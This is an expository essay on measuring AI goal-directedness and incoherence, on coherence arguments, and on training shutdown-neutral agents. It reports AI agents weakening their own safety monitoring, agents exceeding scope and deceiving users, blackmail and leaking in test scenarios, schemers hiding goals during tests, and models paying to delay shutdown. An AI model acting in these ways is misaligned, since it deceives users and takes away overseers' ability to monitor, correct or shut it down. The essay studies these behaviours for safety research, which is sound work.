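Both averages use the same utility function. Even if training has given a model the right values, it may still not give the answers that are best by those values.

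On problems with known answers, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong answer has a utility of 0. The ideal reasoner always scores 1, so the risk is the model's error rate. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, had a risk of 0.042 on school-level word problems and 0.885 on competition mathematics. GPT-5.5 had a risk of 0.431 on the competition problems.

Calling these errors irrational is misleading, since Qwen2.5-72B probably couldn't solve most of the competition problems, whatever its objective. The definition allows this confusion because its ideal reasoner has the best possible parameters, and a model with different parameters can have different abilities. The tests also don't check the model's objective, so a model that was pursuing something else would get the same score as one that tried to answer correctly and failed.

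Qian and He also followed Tülu-3-8B, a small open model, through three stages of training. Its risk on the word problems fell from 0.412 after the first stage to 0.139 after the last. They conclude that value alignment reduces irrationality without eliminating it, but training that only made the model better at mathematics would produce the same figures.

Their voting experiment comes closer to finding unused ability. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer each problem several times and took the most common answer. On MATH, a set of harder problems, its risk fell from 0.451 with two attempts to 0.212 with 32. The model's parameters didn't change, so it could find many correct answers that it didn't reliably give.

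Chat has no answer key, so the researchers had another model compare each reply to a reference reply and assigned a utility of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, stood in for the ideal reasoner, and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the main judge.

On one set of prompts, the stand-in's average utility was only 0.713 out of a possible 1, so better replies may well have existed. The judge may also have favoured replies in its sibling's style. Results changed greatly when models judged their own replies. On another set of prompts, the fully trained Tülu-3-8B had a risk of 0.166 when DeepSeek was the judge and 0.007 when it judged itself. Qwen2.5-72B's self-judged risk was −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, but no model should be able to score below zero against a true ideal. With a stand-in, the score measures only how much lower the judge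 rated one model's replies than another's.

### The agent that overpays

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent keeps paying one supplier too much. It may be trying to get low prices but bargaining badly, or it may be trying to enrich the supplier and succeeding. The company would improve the agent's bargaining in the first case and take the agent out of service in the second.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate lack of ability from lack of pursuit. The paper divides an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, written p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One example is a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward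 function is. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

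- The agent wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and is perfectly rational.
- The agent wants to avoid everything it does, and always picks the worst option.

A program can produce each of these explanations from a description of the agent's behaviour and a few short instructions. No explanation can be much simpler, because every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour. A sensible explanation is probably more complex, since it must also specify which payments were mistakes and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it.

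Even a sensible explanation has an opposite that is almost equally simple. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its reverse. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Any behavior by the purchasing agent that fits "it wants low prices but bargains badly" also fits "it wants high prices but works against that wish, and does so badly". For a similar reason, the mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as the one that always finds it.

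To rule out such explanations, an observer needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People share many of these, so they often agree about what someone was trying to do. Researchers often assume that agents make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out an agent that always picks the worst option, but an observer who relies on it can still mistake a systematic error for a preference. If the purchasing agent overpays because it always misreads one supplier's invoices, the observer may conclude that it likes overpaying.

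The company could instead assume that the agent can bargain as well with this supplier as with others. If the agent gets good prices elsewhere, poor bargaining ability is an unlikely explanation. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption when they use subtasks to estimate what a model can do in a larger task. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but an evaluator should state them, because the conclusion about the agent's goals depends on them.

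### Does the score just measure ability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) suggests a test that an evaluator can apply to any safety score without determining the model's goals. The term means presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

One study combined 12 ability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the benchmarks so that the models' scores differed as much as possible. It then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on various safety benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The study counts correlations below 0.4 as low.

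| Benchmark | What a better score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people are likely to prefer | 0.79 |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −0.67 |

A developer could therefore improve the first two scores just by training a larger model. Sycophancy got worse as models became more able.

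The same study shows how much the choice of measure matters when evaluating a model's beliefs. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, had a correlation of only 0.20. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure has no calibration error, and neither does one that is right 95% of the time and always says 95%, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. An evaluator who used the Brier score to compare the two models' honesty about uncertainty would mostly be measuring how much they know.

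On mathematics problems, rational value risk fails this test by construction, because ranking models by error rate is the same as ranking them by accuracy. Goal-directedness has a better chance of passing because it accounts for each model's ability. Everitt and colleagues found that it wasn't strongly related to ability, but they tested only eight models.

Correlations from so few models can easily mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared two safety benchmarks for AI agents and found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

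They also found that the result can depend on how evaluators score a benchmark. R-Judge asks models to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on the MMLU knowledge test, but the share of safe records they correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16. On the benchmark's official measure, a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models.

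A property can be important even if it correlates highly with ability. A more accurate medical model, for example, will probably harm fewer patients. But developers already have strong reasons to make models more accurate, so an evaluator adds little by reporting the improvement as progress in safety. Safety can also improve separately from ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability more than general gains in ability would predict.

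More capable models can also be less safe. Wang and colleagues found that models with higher scores for knowledge and scientific reasoning tended to complete more customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60). But in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, models with higher scores tended to avoid that behaviour less often (correlation −0.44). If a measure of distance from the ideal agent mostly reflects ability, that distance could shrink from one model to the next while blackmail becomes more common.

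## Separating consistent errors from inconsistent ones

Suppose an AI system that runs a warehouse sends one parcel in ten to the wrong address. If the wrong address is always the same, the system may be diverting goods there on purpose, but if the address changes every time, the system is probably just unreliable. Some researchers find scattered mistakes reassuring because a system whose failures have no consistent pattern doesn't seem to be working towards a goal of its own.

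In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis, that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of any fixed set of goals. The hypothesis challenges a common fear that advanced AI will pursue the wrong goal relentlessly and with great skill. Sohl-Dickstein doubted that intelligence makes agents so single-minded, since people are the smartest animals and constantly undermine their own plans.

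The first evidence came from a small survey described in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well a single consistent set of goals explained each entry's behaviour. None of them knew the hypothesis. In every category, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for consistency.

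These opinions came from eleven people and may mostly reflect how easy each thing is to describe. A thermostat has one obvious goal and a large company has hundreds, but the company has far more influence on the world.

### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the opinions with a measurement. They used a standard way of splitting a predictor's error into two parts:

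error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its separate answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It runs from 0, when the model makes the same errors on every attempt, to 1, when all of its error is scatter.

The arithmetic is simplest for tasks that a model either passes or fails. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and let p be the share of attempts at a task that the model passes. For that task,

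error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p × (1 − p)

With several tasks, the evaluator adds up the variance over all of them and divides it by the total error. Here are the averages per task for three models:

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes every task 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| B: always passes nine tasks and always fails the tenth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
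| C: passes every task 99.9% of the time | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |

On pass-or-fail tasks, error-incoherence is the chance that, after a failed attempt, a fresh attempt at the same task will succeed. Models A and B fail equally often, but trying again after a failure works nine times in ten with Model A and is pointless with Model B.

Model C fails one-hundredth as often as Model A but has a higher error-incoherence score. The score describes the make-up of a model's errors, not their number, so it can rise because the model has become more reliable.

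A low score doesn't prove that a model is pursuing the wrong goal, either. Model B may fail its tenth task every time because it lacks the ability to do it. Bias can come from a lack of ability or from not pursuing the goal, and tests of goal-directedness are designed to separate these two causes.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs checked by automatic tests, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the science questions, they also let the leading models give a probability for every option, so that a model could express uncertainty instead of guessing.

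Their most robust finding was that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held across all the tasks and leading models. In an extreme case, when Claude Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Compared with those of smaller models, their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but at least as inconsistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but in Meta's Llama 3 family, errors on the hardest questions did not become more inconsistent with size.

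Where the score rose, it rose because bias fell faster than variance as models grew. For example, if a larger model cuts bias² from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.15, but variance's share of it rises from half to two thirds.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias again fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If the same were true of advanced AI, a capable system would be more likely to make mistakes in pursuing the right goal than to pursue a wrong goal skilfully.

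*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a forum post, objects that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined towards something else. The objection is fair because the training data contained only one goal, so the experiment couldn't show whether a system that might have learned several goals would settle on the right one.

In a final experiment, the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Averaging did not change the bias, but it divided the variance by the number of answers. Averaging nine of Model A's answers to a two-option question, for example, would reduce the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5.

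The score can also rise, depending on how the evaluator combines the answers. If the evaluator instead takes the majority vote of the nine, and the attempts are independent, the vote is wrong only 0.09% of the time. Model A in effect becomes Model C, and its error-incoherence rises to 0.999. Both methods reduce the harm from scattered errors, so an evaluator can't tell whether a change in the score is good or bad without knowing what caused it.

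### Does longer reasoning cause the scatter?

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the link between reasoning length and inconsistent errors. A commenter under the critical post called the finding "trivially obvious". The commenter argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that there is no reason to expect consistent misalignment to increase too, so the share of inconsistent errors must rise.

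But the bias Hägele and colleagues measured includes consistent failure from lack of ability, which does tend to increase with difficulty. If a task becomes harder and a model's pass rate drops from 90% to 50%, its variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25, but its bias² rises from 0.01 to 0.25. Error-incoherence therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the study could have found that it either rises or falls with difficulty.

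To control for difficulty more directly, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same for software repairs when they split the attempts by number of actions. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain these results.

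The comparison still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning caused incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it. Models may instead reason for longer on attempts that have already gone wrong.

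The questions themselves could be another explanation. A short argument might make only one answer look plausible, while longer arguments could support several. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers whichever model was used. An evaluator can still treat an unusually long attempt as a warning sign without knowing the cause.

### A misleading name

*The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "incoherence" in its conference abstract, and much of the criticism concerned that word. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is one that can't pursue anything effectively. The critical post points out that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent on this measure.

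The measure also differs from coherence in decision theory. If the clinic system whose probabilities for cancer and no cancer added up to 79% gave the same two numbers every time, it would have no variance, but its beliefs would still be incoherent. Conversely, a model with noisy preferences can vary its choices and still follow a single ranking.

Another commenter noted that variation is not always a fault, because the best strategy in many games is to choose at random. For example, the fugitive who picks among the three bridges at random is an ideal player but is still caught one time in three. If an evaluator counts each capture as a failure, that player's error-incoherence is two thirds.

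In a reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers said that the word "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. The team then revised the paper and its blog post, and renamed the measure "error-incoherence".

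The critical post argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' errors. The revised abstract still emphasises the "several settings" in which larger models were "more incoherent". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which is a better description of their results.

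### Failures that an average hides

Some failures matter far more than others, but error-incoherence gives them all the same weight. Take a model that passes 999 tasks 90% of the time and always fails one more, which is to leave a safety monitor switched on. Its error-incoherence is

(999 × 0.09) / (999 × 0.10 + 1) ≈ 0.89

compared with 0.90 if it failed that task only as often as the others. An evaluator who saw only the score would conclude that nearly all the model's failures were random, and would miss the one that most needed attention.

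According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine coding work had weakened its safety monitoring, perhaps through "benign" over-persistence. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. To find out whether such behaviour is consistent, an evaluator would have to put fresh copies of the agent in the same situation many times.

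Repeating each task means testing fewer tasks, though. With 3,000 attempts, an evaluator can try 100 tasks 30 times each, or 3,000 tasks once each. If a model always fails on a kind of task that makes up one in a thousand, the 100 tasks have only about a 10% chance of including one, while the 3,000 have a 95% chance. If the model instead fails at random on one attempt in a thousand, both plans have a 95% chance of catching a failure.

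It is therefore better to test many tasks once and then repeat the ones the model failed. On pass-or-fail tasks, the share of these repeat attempts that succeed is also an estimate of error-incoherence, so the evaluator doesn't need to repeat the tasks the model passed.

For the broad part of such a test, an evaluator can count serious failures instead of averaging over all results. OpenAI did this in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting keeps rare failures visible, but it doesn't show which of them would happen again.

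There is also evidence that some failures are coherent. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its intended scope and acted deceptively. An agent that hides what it has done is choosing actions that fit together, at least for a while. The catalogue selects for deliberate misbehaviour, so it can't show how common such cases are among all failures.

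### Hidden goals and badly chosen goals

The critical post also says that the study assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning AI systems that hide a harmful goal until they can act on it. One of the researchers answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want.

An evaluator can measure the consistent errors caused by a hidden goal only if the model acts on that goal during testing. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them might make only a few careless slips, so its measured errors would be almost all variance. If it then pursued its hidden goal consistently after deployment, those failures would be almost all bias, but no test would have recorded them.

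The goal that developers train into a system can itself be wrong. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. The first is the gap between what the model does on average and what its training rewarded. The second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was not meaningful in their experiments, because the targets were correct answers and working software.

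This gap could be large in practice. Suppose a developer wants a clinic's system to help patients but trains it to increase the number of biopsies billed. Early versions might make many scattered mistakes. Later versions would get better at increasing billed biopsies, and their remaining failures to help patients would all favor more biopsies. An evaluator who measured the system against the billing target would see the errors disappear altogether.

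Hägele and colleagues expect this part of the bias to dominate when the training goal is badly specified, because better models will have less of every other kind of error. They therefore recommend relatively more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores it. So even in their view, scattered errors in today's models are not a reason to stop worrying about consistent ones.

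### Does inconsistency protect people?

Hägele and colleagues think their results make it somewhat more likely that advanced AI will fail by accident, as factories and power stations do, rather than by pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

An accident can kill as many people as sabotage, but it is usually easier to prevent because nothing is trying to get around the safeguards. The plant could have a second copy of the model repeat every decision and raise an alarm if the two disagreed. If the copies are like Model A and fail independently, both will fail on about 1% of tasks. Two copies of Model B will both fail on 10% of tasks, so the second copy doesn't help. Error-incoherence shows how much a repeated attempt by the same model can help.

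Combining many attempts works best for decisions that can wait. Hägele and colleagues note that it is impractical when an agent acts in the world, because the agent usually can't undo its actions. For example, an agent running a nuclear plant can't undo a meltdown the way an evaluator can discard a bad answer to a science question.

A disorderly agent also poses risks beyond accidents, because it can waste much of its effort and still be powerful. Sohl-Dickstein allowed for this in 2023, when he suggested that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies consistently. An agent with an ability of 100 that applies only half of it would have an effective ability of 50, compared with 9 for an agent with an ability of 10 that applies 90%. People, for example, are far less single-minded than ants but have much more power over ants than ants have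 over them.

If a model does have a harmful aim, the protection from inconsistency depends on how many steps the harm takes. Suppose a plan needs 20 steps in a row, and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the plan only about 12% of the time:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Some harms take only one step, such as publishing a password. A model that does this at random on one action in a thousand has a 63% chance of doing it at least once in 1,000 actions, even if its other actions serve no particular goal.

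Repeated attempts also weaken the protection against long plans. If 100 copies of the model each try the 20-step plan independently, at least one will almost certainly succeed. About 88 would fail along the way, giving people many chances to notice if the failures left traces and someone was looking. The copies might also have different aims. One of the researchers argued in reply to the critical post that people would be in a much better position if a model's unwanted goals varied between copies and over time. Such copies would be less likely to work together, though a single session could still do serious damage.

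Whether any of this protection lasts depends on whether errors stay scattered as AI improves. Hägele and colleagues give two reasons why they might. Small deviations accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. And very few of the ways a complex system could behave involve steadily pursuing one goal, so it is hard to train a system to do so. The critical post replies that very few of those ways involve writing grammatical English either, but training produced that. AI companies are also working hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems reliably over long periods.

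Much of that work involves error correction. Suppose the agent with the 20-step plan learns to check each step and gets one more try whenever a step fails. Its chance of getting a step right rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing the plan rises from 12% to 82%. Customers will want agents that check their work this way, because it also helps with booking travel and repairing software. But the checks compare each step with what the agent is trying to do, so they reduce inconsistent errors without correcting a harmful aim.

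## Agents designed to depart from the ideal

Scattered errors may limit what a misaligned system can do, but nobody designed them as a safeguard and developers are working to remove them. Some researchers want to design agents to depart from expected utility theory in ways that keep people in control. Whether such a design could last depends partly on whether capable agents will end up maximising expected utility whatever their designers intend, as some have long argued.

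### The coherence argument

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro put forward a version of this argument in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, later defended it:

1. If an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, a series of choices it finds acceptable can leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. A highly capable agent won't let this happen.
3. So a highly capable agent will maximise expected utility.

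The usual illustration of step 1 is a money pump against circular preferences. A trader charging one cent per swap can take the agent round a circle of three options 1,000 times and make $30. A capable agent would presumably notice and give up one of the preferences, which would bring it closer to maximising expected utility. This worries safety researchers because an expected utility maximiser with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and keep itself running.

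In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes step 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links expected utility to their four axioms, not to losses. The Dutch book theorem is about losses, but it applies only to beliefs. The complete class theorem links avoiding bad strategies to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The argument therefore has to rely on money pumps, which work less well against incomplete preferences than against circular ones.

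### A painting, a sculpture and a dollar

An AI agent that manages a museum's collection has no preference between a valuable painting and a certain sculpture. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer whichever one came with an extra dollar. But it also has no preference between the sculpture and the painting minus a dollar, although it prefers the painting to the painting minus a dollar. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

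A dealer offers the agent the sculpture in exchange for the painting, and then offers to reverse the trade for a $1 fee. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences. If the agent decides on each offer by tossing a coin, it has a one in four chance of accepting both and ending up with the painting and a dollar less than it started with.

The agent with circular preferences wants each trade it makes, whereas the museum's agent merely has nothing against its trades, so it can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has traded the painting for the sculpture, it keeps the sculpture rather than pay a dollar to get the painting back. Thornley argued that this rule blocks every money pump aimed at completeness. The rule also never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its preferences are transitive, it knows which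 offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defended all four axioms with money pumps in a 2022 book, thinks it is irrational for an agent's preferences to depend on the past. For example, two museums might own identical sculptures and receive the same offer of the painting for a dollar. The first museum gave up the painting yesterday, while the second never had it. The rule makes the first museum's agent refuse but lets the second's accept, even though they face the same options.

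Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that it matters little whether this is irrational, because developers only need to be able to build an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it, which is clearly possible. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they don't directly apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

John Wentworth and David Lorell raised another objection in 2023, one that involves no dealer. They argued that agents with incomplete preferences can often gain by committing in advance to a plan that fills the gaps. Suppose the museum's agent accepts only changes that harm neither its paintings nor its sculptures. Tomorrow it will receive one of two equally likely offers. One would improve the paintings by 3 points and worsen the sculptures by 1, and the other would do the reverse. The agent would refuse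 either offer. But if it commits today to accepting whichever one comes, each collection gains 1 point on average. An agent that keeps making such commitments will act more and more as if it had a fixed exchange rate between paintings and sculptures, as completeness requires.

The philosopher Adam Bales has also examined whether the need to avoid exploitation would make advanced AI maximise expected utility, and concludes that the simple argument fails. An agent needs to avoid only the losing trades it will actually meet. Capable agents may well become more coherent where incoherence would lead to losses, but this doesn't show that every departure from the ideal will disappear, and a designer could try to preserve one.

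### Why useful agents care about the off switch

The gap that interests Thornley concerns the shutdown problem. This is the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing of the button, and otherwise does its job well. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, summarise Thornley's earlier proof that this is hard in two steps:

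1. An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers the opposite will try to cause it.
2. An agent that is discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

An example shows why the first step holds. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to shutting down now and 12 to carrying on. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it, so the expected utility is 11. If the agent cuts that chance to 10%, the expected utility is 11.8. It will interfere unless doing so lowers its utility by more than 0.8.

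The second step holds because an agent with complete preferences is neutral only when the two outcomes are exactly equal, and a useful agent has to notice small changes in their value. Suppose it gives both a utility of 10. If it then finds one more useful thing to do tomorrow, the utility of staying on may rise to 10.1, and the agent will prefer to stay on. If tomorrow's work looks slightly worse, it will prefer to be off.

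The proof requires only part of expected utility theory. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) lists six assumptions behind the first step, including that preferences are transitive and that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices. Thorstad disputes a third assumption, that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button and not about the tampering itself. The second step needs completeness, which Thornley proposes to give up.

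### No preference about how long to run

A trajectory is one possible course of an agent's existence, from start to shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a one-hour run that earns its user $100 to a one-hour run that earns $50, but have no preference between either one and any two-hour run, however profitable. Thornley defines having no preference behaviourally, as choosing at random.

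Thornley argues that such an agent need not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run, whatever it does. It therefore chooses between gambles over the same set of lengths. If you didn't mind which ice cream you won on a prize wheel, you wouldn't bribe the operator to favour one flavour. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths shouldn't give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality.

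Here is Thornley's example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each time of shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip if shutdown is early and 3 if it is late, while resisting gives 0 and 2, so the agent allows it, even though its goal is useless to people. The proposal's main attraction is that it is meant to work when developers have failed to give an agent the right goal.

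The protection works only when resisting shutdown would set back the agent's other goals. An agent might still build its paperclip factory on top of the only off switch because that was the most convenient site. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. An agent might also create new agents that aren't neutral. Thornley points out that exact copies would be neutral too, and that making a capable agent without this property would probably take a training process that people could notice. The second point is less reassuring if the agent's job is to train other models.

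Neutral agents can still invest for the future. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late, so Neutrality alone doesn't determine the choice. In Thornley's fuller version of Neutrality, the agent adds up the utility for each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is. Counting early shutdown and then late, taking the $1 gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

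But the agent would also invest if there were a 99% chance of shutdown before the payoff, in which case investing is worth 3 cents on average. Developers could train it to give late shutdown less weight, but the weights wouldn't adjust as the chance of shutdown changed.

### Training for neutrality

To measure how evenly an agent chooses between lengths, researchers use entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability:

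Neutrality score = −Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the chance that the agent ends up with length l. An agent that always chooses the same length scores 0. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 bit, and a 90/10 split scores

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

Four equally likely lengths would score 2 bits, so scores are comparable only between tasks with the same number of lengths.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grids, following an earlier study of simpler agents, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. In one grid, the agent could reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown time, but a coin worth 4 only by pressing the button first. With ordinary rewards, agents learn to choose the same shutdown time almost always.

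The researchers instead had each agent attempt the same grid many times, and reduced the reward for repeating a length:

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (coins collected / most coins available at that length)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current attempt, n is how many earlier attempts had the same length, and k is the number of possible lengths. Suppose λ is 0.8 and there are two lengths. After three long attempts and one short one, a perfect long attempt earns 0.8 and a perfect short one earns 1.25. The agent can't remember its earlier attempts, so it can't alternate. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

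Cullen and colleagues also measured Usefulness, the average share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collected. They tested the agents on new grids, using two standard training methods, PPO and A2C:

| Method | Reward | Neutrality score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO | Reduced for repeats | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
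| A2C | Reduced for repeats | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A score of 0.75 is about what a 79/21 split between two lengths would give, so these agents still chose one length more often. Agents with ordinary rewards were more useful on the training grids but less useful on new ones. The researchers suspect that random choices kept the neutral agents from overfitting.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts described tasks such as writing a policy memo. The model could keep the normal shutdown time and produce a memo scoring 7 or 6, or request more time and produce one scoring 10 or 8. Before training, Qwen nearly always requested more time. After training, both models split almost evenly between the best short option and the best long one, with Neutrality scores above 0.99, and hardly ever chose the lower-scoring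 option of either length.

A harder test was whether the models would pay to delay shutdown, which their training had not covered. In one prompt, the model had to write a speech for a mayor:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the chances | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

Training cut the average probability of changing the chances from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, changing the chances was the more likely choice on more than half of the prompts for each model, and afterwards on 1% or fewer. These are large changes, but a neutral agent would never pay. A model that pays with 30% probability each time has a 97% chance of paying to delay shutdown at least once in ten opportunities.

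In a control test, changing the chances of shutdown also improved the score at every length, so a neutral agent should have done it. Qwen usually did, but Llama, after training, tended to avoid influencing shutdown at all. This suggests that Llama had learned a different rule from the one its training was meant to teach, even if avoiding any influence may sound safer.

### A safety property that looks like a defect

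A perfectly neutral memo-writer would fail a test for complete preferences. Offered a memo scoring 7 after a short run or one scoring 8 after a long run, it would choose each half the time, and it would still do so if the long-run memo's score rose to 10. But it would always choose a long-run memo scoring 10 over a long-run memo scoring 8. No utility function fits these choices, because the short-run memo would need the same utility as both long-run memos.

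The neutral agent would also do worse than the ideal on regret. When the best memos score 7 and 10, it averages 8.5, which is 1.5 below the maximum. Qwen before training would have come close to the ideal on both tests. An evaluator who ranked the two by distance from the ideal would therefore prefer Qwen before training, even though it almost always asks to keep running.

The result also depends on how the evaluator asks. Mazeika and colleagues treated a fifty-fifty split as indifference, and an evaluator who did the same would have to improve one of the options and ask again to find a gap. Thornley notes that these agents' preferences are complete in deployment, where every choice is between gambles over the same lengths. A test that used only realistic, uncertain choices could therefore miss the gap that the developers deliberately created.

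It would be better to test for completeness among options with the same shutdown time, and to check separately that the agent has no preference between shutdown times. Other gaps in the agent's preferences don't make it safer. For example, being unable to rank two treatments doesn't make a clinic's system easier to switch off.

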